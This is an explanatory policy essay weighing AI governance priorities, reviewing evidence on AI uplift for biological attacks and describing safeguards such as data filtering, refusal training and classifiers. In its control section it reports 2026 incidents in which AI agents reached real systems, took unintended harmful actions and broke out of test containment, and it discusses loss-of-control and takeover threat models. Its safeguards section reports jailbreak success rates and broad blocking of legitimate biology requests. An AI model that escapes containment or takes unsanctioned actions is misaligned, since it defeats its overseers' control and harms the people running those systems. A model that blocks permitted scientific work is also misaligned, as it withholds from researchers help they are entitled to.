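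Advocates of putting jobs first also argue that governments cannot build benefit systems in a crisis. The pandemic only partly supports them, because the US Congress expanded benefits quickly but could not repair the systems that had to deliver them. In March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people. It chose a flat sum largely because many states' old computer systems could not quickly calculate a share of each person's former pay. Many people waited months for their money, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

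This is a good reason to repair those systems before any wave of layoffs, just as it is for building disease surveillance before an outbreak. It does not answer the objection for the worst biological attacks, which could kill far more people than job loss would. The objection is much weaker for cyber-defence, because most victims of cyberattacks recover, while a 50-year-old who loses a career may never earn as much again.

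## Three views that reject the choice

People who would put attacks first and people who would put jobs first both assume that governments have to choose. One group of critics thinks governments can avoid the choice, because different institutions deal with each danger. A second group expects AI to change society slowly enough for existing institutions to cope. A third thinks both sides overlook a larger danger, that people could lose control of AI or that a few people could gain too much power by controlling it.

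### Advancing every domain together

Advocates of a joint programme argue that work in every domain can go ahead at the same time. A health ministry buying respirators uses almost none of the resources that a labour ministry needs to pay unemployment benefits. Software companies can fix flaws while DNA suppliers screen orders, and neither has to wait for wage insurance reform.

They also argue on political grounds that a government that wants the public to accept AI would have to offer both safety and a share of the gains. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI have little reason to welcome it just because it is secure, and income support won't reassure people who fear an epidemic. The AP-NORC poll is consistent with this, since Americans rated protecting workers about as important as keeping AI under human control. But the poll didn't test whether people would turn against AI if they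 got only one of the two.

Anthropic released its safety and economic frameworks together, so it evidently doesn't think work on job loss competes with work on safety. Passing two laws is much harder than publishing two documents, however, and the people who would write the laws seldom work together. In *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, recommends bringing together specialists in AI policy and economic policy. It also notes a lack of rigorous data on which tasks AI can perform. Labour ministries need that data, and the people who test models are well placed to collect it.

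Microsoft's paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) shows how a programme of this kind might divide the work. It proposes mandatory government testing before release. Cloud companies would check who is renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, as banks check who is opening an account. Each AI agent would have an accountable owner and permissions limited to its task, and a safety brake outside the model could pause the agent or shut it down. Software companies would fix flaws faster, and DNA suppliers would screen customers and orders more strictly. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also wants the government to have the power to halt or delay a release, according to ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026).

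Jobs and household income do not appear in the paper's table of contents or executive summary. Microsoft acknowledges that the framework doesn't address every risk, and the framework is better described as a joint safety programme than as one for all four domains.

*AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), covers more ground. It starts from five futures for AI: progress levels off, a few companies dominate, the US and China race each other, an incident leads to international cooperation, or AI systems automate their own improvement. Evaluators scored more than forty measures for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each future, and CFG kept the twenty that did well throughout. It warns European governments against choosing only their favourites, because many of the measures depend on one another. A shared European AI laboratory,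 for example, would need the computing centres that another measure provides. This goes further than saying that all the measures can advance at once, since some could only advance together.

Critics of joint programmes object that listing priorities doesn't rank them. Partnership on AI's six priorities range from the security of AI agents to national sovereignty, and a minister who can pass only half of them can't tell from the list which to drop. The domains also compete for staff more than the argument for joint programmes allows. CFG itself writes that all of its recommendations require technical experts inside government. Suppose a government has 50 such experts, and that testing models would take 30, protecting hospital networks 20 and repairing the computers that pay benefits 15. The three projects need 65 people, so at least one will have to wait or shrink, even if three different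 ministries run them.

Advocates can fairly reply that a programme may include everything and still set an order. CFG, for example, puts cyber-defence ahead of jobs. It rates six measures as very urgent, including AI-powered cyber-defence for critical infrastructure, and treats protecting the tax base against job displacement as a long-term task. None of its twenty measures is devoted to biosecurity or unemployment insurance. But setting an order brings back the choice that the programme was supposed to avoid.

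Choosing only measures that do well in every future can also mean rejecting a better one. Suppose there are five possible futures. A plan for emergency payments is worth 12 points in the one with sudden mass layoffs and nothing in the others, while another measure is worth 3 points in all five. If the futures are equally likely, the emergency plan is worth 2.4 points on average and the other measure is better. If mass layoffs have a 30 percent chance, the emergency plan is worth 3.6 points and is better. Someone who keeps only measures that do well everywhere would reject it in both cases. CFG considers the path of AI radically uncertain, which is a reason to distrust such percentages, but its method could still leave out good insurance against a single bad outcome.

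The case for the joint programme is strongest for money and equipment that one domain can use without taking them from another, and weakest for scarce experts and legislators' time.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question how much of this needs a special policy for AI. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic political measures or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects will depend on how institutions adopt it. They don't mean that AI is harmless or unimportant.

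On jobs, they argue that inventing a method, building a product with it and getting organisations to use the product happen at different speeds. Electric power hardly affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices before they gained much from it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn from mistakes on public roads. If AI spreads through the economy in the same way, workers and benefit agencies will have decades to adapt.

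Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse separately in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a factory. They argue that what matters is whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and how well society can absorb the attacks that succeed.

They want most defences to be downstream of the model, where an attack would do its damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a customer selling shoes from one stealing passwords, because the harmful part of the plan isn't in the request. An email filter can look for suspicious patterns across many messages, and a browser can block the fake website. In biology, suppliers can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials whether or not the buyer used AI. Most of these defences are the responsibility of existing institutions.

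Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on publishing model weights. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and the two researchers estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They also warn that if many organisations depend on the same few models, one flaw could expose all of them. They object less to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

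This implies that governments should strengthen pandemic prevention because pandemics are dangerous, not because AI has made them a higher priority. However, Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that, if they are right, inequality, surveillance and heavy job losses in particular occupations matter far more than catastrophic risks. Their position is therefore closer to putting jobs first than the word "normal" suggests, although they expect most job losses to come slowly.

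The most serious difficulty comes from their own account of slow adoption, because defenders have to adopt technology too. Before a hospital uses an automated defence, it has to make sure the system won't disconnect a ventilator, while a thief can try out an AI agent immediately and lose little if it fails. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly says that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, so AI-assisted attacks are likely to grow (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If institutions take decades to change, downstream defences could arrive too late.

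The early evidence was mixed. By September 2026 software companies were issuing patches at record rates, and Martin found that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But in December Smith described a "dramatic surge in cyberattacks", according to ABC News.

Other critics think AI itself will advance too fast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI systems will begin improving themselves within two to ten years and soon overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market, but he thinks AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and he considers this a reason for extraordinary measures.

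In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) now concede part of the point. They write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now treat AI-assisted cyberattacks as an urgent risk and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They still think the gradual picture holds, because badly behaved agents attracted wide attention while still far from causing serious harm.

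These concessions weaken their timetable more than their case for downstream defences. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, reaches a similar conclusion from a more alarming premise. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that misuse could kill thousands or even millions of people. She still prefers building resilience to strict nonproliferation, which she thinks would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

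A more practical weakness is that governments have had these options for years and done little with them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this, and blame it partly on how hard it has become for the US government to pass laws and coordinate agencies. Restricting a few companies is easier than improving thousands of hospitals, schools and power stations. A government that can't make those improvements may have to settle for restricting companies, even if that works less well.

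### Why ordinary technology does not mean no regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject licences for powerful models, as do people who oppose mandates because they slow development, a position sometimes called innovation-first. But Narayanan and Kapoor regard the conflict between regulation and innovation as false. They point out that a US law passed in 2000 helped online commerce by making electronic signatures valid, and that clear federal rules in 2016 led to many more registered drones. They also support transparency requirements and mandatory incident reporting.

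Innovation-first advocates worry more about the harm a delay would do. If a better model would have led to a vaccine a year earlier, people may die while regulators review the model. A rival country may also use the time to catch up. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, argues that the West must not slow its defensive abilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. The writer rejects comparisons between AI and older technologies, so someone can oppose slowing AI because they think it is extraordinary. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses*, a more partisan commentary, attacks calls to regulate and slow AI.

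In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that the value of AI to a country is what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains $1,000 billion from AI and loses $400 billion in these ways, while a more careful country gains $800 billion and loses $100 billion. The careful country is $100 billion ahead.

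Real rules differ in whether they work out like that. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is a small burden and could prevent repeated failures. Making every new model wait six months would be a much larger burden, and would have to prevent much more harm to be worthwhile. The innovation-first view therefore gives good reason to compare the burdens of particular mandates, but little reason to reject them all.

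### Putting control of AI first

Some people accept that attacks and job losses are serious but would put one or more of three other dangers first. AI systems could act against people's wishes in ways that nobody can stop. AI could take over the research that produces better AI, so that progress outruns human oversight. A small group could use advanced AI to gain lasting power over everyone else.

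Anthropic already counts loss of control and automated research among its most severe risks. The case for ranking them above biological weapons and cyberattacks is that they would make almost everything else worse. If automated research doubled the speed of progress, a hospital network that needs two years to replace its equipment would face as many new attack methods in that time as now appear in four years. Workers would have less time to retrain, and biological safeguards would become outdated sooner. A government that makes a mistake about unemployment insurance can correct it later only if people still control the systems that run the economy.

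The journalist Thompson adds that the first country with self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage in global power. A company could gain one too. In CFG's scenario where a few companies dominate, Europe's main problems include concentrated power and displaced workers, because governments would depend on firms that could restrict access or demand concessions.

Several well-known figures now share this concern. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has warned of losing control of AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). TheWrap reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, reports that Amodei has called for slowing the development of frontier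 models and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Microsoft wants limits on AI research that tighten as the systems doing the research become more autonomous.

The strongest recent evidence comes from security evaluations in the summer of 2026, when models from several leading developers reached real computer systems and took harmful actions that their developers hadn't intended. These incidents show that the problem can arise without superintelligence.

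Security specialists mostly interpret the incidents differently. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the test environments were faulty and that companies could have prevented the failures by following years-old cybersecurity standards. Experts quoted by Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, also think established security practices and policy choices can largely control the risk. If they are right, the incidents belong under cyber-defence and don't justify a new top priority.

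However, poor containment explains how an agent got out, but not why it tried to. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, but they don't consider the control of more capable agents a solved problem. The companies had these methods and failed to use them, which is a good argument for requiring them by law. The incidents strongly support better containment now. They are much weaker evidence that AI could take over the world by 2030, since the agents were caught and most got in by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

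Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advised policymakers in 2025 to spend most of their effort on more urgent risks while still learning about existential risk. The advice predates the incidents of 2026 and now seems less persuasive for containment than for more distant scenarios.

Supporters of this ranking say officials pay so much attention to biology and cyberattacks because security agencies already know how to handle them. These agencies have laboratories, intelligence sources and decades of rules for pathogens and computer intrusions, but no experience of regaining control over an AI system. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) offers some indirect support. It contrasts older dangers such as nuclear weapons, which few countries controlled, with AI, which works in many domains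 and spreads quickly between states and companies.

Habit is a plausible explanation, but there is no good evidence about how much it influenced officials. Familiarity can also be a sound reason to start with a problem, because an agency that can already screen pathogens may achieve more per dollar than one that first has to work out what controlling an AI would require. Work on that question is still at an early stage. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom establish what control is. According to Giella, the government is addressing the subject through a White House task force on superintelligence, which is working with AI laboratories on their internal controls.

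The three dangers in this group can also call for opposite policies. Smith has raised the possibility of moving the riskiest AI research into government laboratories. This would leave fewer places where control could fail, but it would put some of the most powerful systems in the hands of one government. Publishing model weights would give more people access to powerful systems, but control could then fail in more places. Someone who ranks "control of AI" first therefore still has to say whether they worry more about the systems themselves or about whoever owns them.

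### The questions on which the views divide

Much of the disagreement, including the one between those who put attacks first and those who put jobs first, comes from different answers to six factual questions:

1. How much does AI add to what a biological attacker could already do, and how many people would try?
2. Does AI help cyberattackers more than defenders, and does the balance change once hospitals and other slow institutions have adopted it?
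3. How much time do restrictions on leading developers buy before others can offer similar models, and can defenders use that time?
4. How fast will employers replace workers with AI, and how many of those workers will regain their earlier earnings?
5. Can AI soon do most AI research by itself, and would today's methods of controlling AI agents still work if it did?
6. Do programmes in different domains need the same money, experts and legislative time, or can governments really pursue them together?

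## How much AI adds to the risk of a biological attack

Biological misuse is a sensible priority for AI policy only if models add to the danger. Since 2023, researchers have used several methods to measure how much AI helps people with biological tasks. In the largest studies, it helped novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer but only slightly, if at all, with laboratory work.

### Four separate obstacles

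Someone trying to cause an epidemic would need to know what to do, have the hands-on skill to do it, obtain the materials and equipment, and release the result in a way that infects people. Meeting one of these requirements does little to meet the others. Someone who knows the method may still contaminate their cultures, and a skilled technician may be unable to find a willing supplier.

A model can help an attacker most with knowledge, because it can explain papers and suggest why an experiment failed. It can help less with hands-on skill. It might judge from a photograph whether cells look healthy, but the user still has to do the work. It can't supply materials, and DNA suppliers that screen their orders may refuse even a well-advised attacker. It can't carry out a release either, though it might help someone plan one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review of the early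 evidence, treats access to knowledge as only one part of what an attack requires.

An attacker has to overcome all four obstacles, so the chances multiply. As an invented example, suppose someone has a 60 percent chance of finding adequate instructions, a 5 percent chance of carrying them out in the laboratory, a 20 percent chance of getting the materials and a 20 percent chance of an effective release. The overall chance is 0.12 percent. Perfect instructions would raise it to 0.2 percent. Doubling the chance of laboratory success to 10 percent would instead raise it to 0.24 percent. An AI model's high score on a knowledge test could therefore mean a lot of extra risk or very little, depending on which obstacles were holding attackers back.

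### What models know about virology

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. It presents practical problems, such as a failed experiment, and many questions include images. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model, treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

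Virologists averaged 22 percent on the test. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any help except AI or colleagues. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent in 2025. The best model of the time beat 94 percent of the virologists, even in their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58 percent.

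The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a correct answer has to pick out all the true ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, will get a five-statement question right about 24 percent of the time. At 90 percent per statement, the figure is 59 percent. So the gap between the average virologist and Claude Mythos 5.1 could be roughly that between 75 and 90 percent accuracy on single statements. That is still a real advantage, because it means fewer than half as many mistakes.

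### Novices and experts at a computer

Testing a model by itself doesn't show what a person can do with it. In a 2023 exercise, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but the exercise had no comparison group. RAND researchers then randomly assigned teams, 45 people in all, to plan an attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reports that the teams with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students in 2024 and found improvements too small to rule out chance.

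In later trials by developers, AI helped participants more. People using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's trials did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which was one reason for the stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In 2026, Anthropic reported a larger trial with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

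Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, recruited 57 novices for eight sets of biology tasks. Participants worked either with only the internet or with AI models as well, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people without a science background took the written tests and alternated between the two conditions, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without the models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

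AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about 3.4 times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, which was higher than the experts' score. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices went from 10 to 41 percent, while experts scored 31. On molecular biology, experts scored 33 percent and novices with AI scored 25.

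AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the group without it scored 58 percent and the group with it scored 53 percent. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper describing the method, and they suspect this meant participants had to read the right source but not search for it. A missing instruction and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable, but it suggests that much of AI's help lies in finding the right source.

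These effects are large, but the results on the written tests come from only ten people, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Because the experts had a short time limit, the study doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot would beat a virologist who had a day to think.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from Active Site, a non-profit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

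Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and involved a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

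The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Among those with AI, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

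So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them, but they almost certainly did not increase them fivefold.

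The 5 percent success rate does not measure how many novices could make a dangerous virus by themselves, because Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to join the stages together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. That is a reason for some caution, but funders had no authority over the design, and the team publicly registered its main measure before the work began.

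### Why high scores did not carry over

Participants in both studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer AI can't explain why novices gained so much more at a computer than in the laboratory. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because the laboratory result has a wide uncertainty range. The rest probably comes from the steps between getting a model's answer and finishing an experiment.

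Experts write the questions in written tests and include the technical terms and details a model needs. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. In the Active Site trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to order the right things.

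Novices also fail to obtain much of what a model knows, even on tasks outside the laboratory. On the molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 49 percent, about twice the score of novices who had models to help them. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

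Other skills are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn to keep a culture sterile by watching someone do it than by reading about it. If so, better ways of delivering help could matter as much as more knowledge. A model that monitored the user's work through a camera and pointed out mistakes as they happened might close much of the gap, even with no added knowledge of virology.

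### How far these results apply to late 2026

The models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by late 2026. Newer models can provide more information, and people have had longer to learn how to use AI, so uplift in the laboratory has probably grown, but no comparable trial has measured the increase. The newest evidence comes mainly from computer tests, expert ratings and exercises that developers run themselves.

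Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model scored 81 and 87 percent on two long virology design tasks, just above the 80 percent that the company considers notable. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model the top rating, which would mean that it matches a world-leading specialist. Experts who had also tested its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower, and the two models scored almost the same on the Virology Capabilities Test. Biological ability seems to have risen little between the two models, although general ability improved.

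In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with AI specialists for 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. This suggests that AI can largely make up for missing expertise when the user already has scientific training. However, every team had an AI model, so the exercise can't show how much the model contributed, though seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

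The weaknesses that Anthropic found would matter most to novices. The model gave optimistic plans, got scales wrong by a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. Something similar seems to have held back Active Site's participants, so repeating that study with newer models might again show less uplift than the models' test scores suggest.

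Anthropic separates help with known weapons from help with new ones. It treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, but does not think the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need for a new one. It reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5.5 in a second *System Card* (2026) three weeks later. In June, however, Anthropic called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

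A company that is unsure which classification fits its model has reason to choose the one with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it can't say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 passes the lower threshold. Its classifications, like OpenAI's High capability label for GPT-5.6, are therefore good evidence that developers can no longer rule out uplift, but they reveal little about how much exists. Anthropic kept strong biological safeguards on the general version of its next model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

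Independent testing would help show how much AI adds to the risk. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had outperformed biologists with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments, a finding consistent with the written test results. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, asked for larger trials with human participants, new tests built with outsiders and independent risk assessments.

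### Agents that run biological design tools

Besides chatbots, biological design tools could also help an attacker. These are specialised programs that scientists use to design or analyse molecules, and many are trained on data such as DNA and protein sequences. A researcher might use one to propose a protein that binds to a tumour. Many of these tools are hard to use because the user has to prepare data in the right form, write small programs and interpret technical results. An AI agent could do much of this work for the user.

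The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes two dangers. Agents could let less skilled people use existing biological tools, and they could help skilled people design something more harmful than they could have managed before. The first danger doesn't require any advance in biology. According to the brief, RAND researchers found in June 2026 that agents could already do initial work in choosing and operating several of these tools.

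The brief draws on conversations with experts and calls its concerns preliminary. It doesn't measure how much more anyone could do with an agent, and a design still has to work in a laboratory. But it identifies a risk that trials with novices would miss, because better designs could help trained biologists much more. They already have the hands-on skill that most of Active Site's participants lacked. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each would need less help to become dangerous.

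### What forecasters conclude

Estimates of the overall risk still depend on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how various AI abilities would change that chance.

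*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a later survey, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters before Active Site's results were known and 65 of them afterwards. Their question was broader because it also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, and it explicitly covered accidents as well as attacks.

| Survey | Assumption | Median risk in 2028 |
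|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | None | 0.3% |
| | AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| | The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues (all forecasters) | Before Active Site's results | 0.3% |
| | After Active Site's results | 0.2% |
| | A repeat finds 25% success with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |

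A risk of 0.3 percent a year means one such epidemic every 333 years on average, and 1.5 percent means one every 67 years. The fall to 0.4 percent is from 1.25 percent, in the influenza scenario. The experts did not apply it to the 1.5 percent risk.

Most participants in the first survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk is now 1.5 percent, five times the original figure. But it would be a mistake to quote this as the experts' current estimate, because the median in the later survey was still 0.3 percent, for a broader kind of event. The surveys had different participants, so the results don't prove that anyone changed their mind. Experts may find the prospect of AI passing a written test more alarming than the fact that it has passed one.

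Median expert forecasts deserve some caution. Before the results came out, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' study expected 27 percent of Active Site's AI group to succeed, about five times the actual figure. Virologists expected 40 percent, while generalist forecasters expected 16 percent, the closest of the groups. Estimates of the risk itself varied even more, with the middle half of the initial estimates running from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

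### Which results would change minds

If a repeat of the Active Site trial with late-2026 models found 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without, people who doubt that AI adds much would have reason to reconsider. By the usual statistical standards, about 50 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference that large, so the original trial would probably have detected it too. The forecasters expected only 7 percent success with AI in a 2026 repeat.

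Reassuring people who worry that AI adds to the risk would take a much bigger study. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent would take about 435 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had. Participants would also need time to practise with the models, because a determined attacker could practise for months. Another null result from 150 beginners would rule out a dramatic effect in beginners but not a doubling.

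Both sides would probably learn more from a trial with experienced biologists. Some could do harmless laboratory work with the newest AI agents and design tools, while others did the same work without them. If the AI group did no better, it would be hard to argue that AI has made biological attacks more urgent than other pandemic threats, at least for now. If it did much better, the poor results of novices would give little reason to think the risk is low.

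## Safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks

Developers and governments are already acting, although they do not know exactly how much AI adds to the danger. Developers restrict the information their models provide, DNA suppliers can refuse orders, and surveillance, respirators and vaccines can limit the harm once a pathogen is spreading. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, experts expected safeguards on models and DNA orders to remove most of the risk that AI would otherwise add.

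Using several safeguards helps because an attacker has to get past all of them. If three safeguards each stopped 80 percent of attackers independently, only 0.8 percent would get through. Real safeguards aren't independent, since someone clever enough to trick a model is also more likely to know how to disguise a DNA order, so more than 0.8 percent would get through.

### Removing training data and teaching refusals

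A developer can start by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Software scans the documents and drops those that look hazardous, such as papers on making a virus spread more easily. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models far smaller than frontier ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation and did not noticeably harm performance on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, and the models resisted this much better than models with other safeguards.

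Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so an AI agent that can search the web may find and use what its developer removed. A frontier model might infer some of the missing material from the ordinary biology left in its training data. Filtering also withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from attackers.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This costs little to run, but the knowledge is still in the model, and people find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that extract it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports that about 86 percent of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks worked on a version of Claude protected only by its refusal training.

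### Classifiers and the requests they wrongly block

When Sharma and colleagues added classifiers, the success rate fell to 4.4 percent. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks the user's request and the model's answer, and can stop the exchange. A trick that works on the main model therefore has to get past the classifier too. In this test, the classifiers increased the computing power needed by about 24 percent and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest in February 2025, one participant still found a single jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

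Classifiers were central to the safeguards that Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic focused on blocking universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question, because someone building a weapon would need many answers. It also reviewed conversations afterwards and paid outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic warned at the time that the safeguards' effectiveness might change as attackers adapted. OpenAI's safeguards for its ChatGPT agent, activated that July, used a fast classifier to detect content about biology and a slower model to judge whether it was dangerous.

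Anthropic broadened its safeguards in 2026, launching Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology requests blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When a classifier detects such a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic chose this approach because harmless and harmful work can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from studying toxic parts of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

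At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure isn't an error rate, because it includes correct blocks, and it also covers requests about cybersecurity and other restricted subjects. Because it is an average, it doesn't show differences between users, such as a microbiologist who might encounter the classifiers all day and a lawyer who might never encounter them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93 to 56 percent in independent testing.

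In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Most everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now get through, but the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), arguing that without such broad blocking, the public would have had to use the weaker model for everything. This argument is convincing for most users, who lose access occasionally and otherwise get a better model, but weak for biologists, who get almost none of the benefit in their own work.

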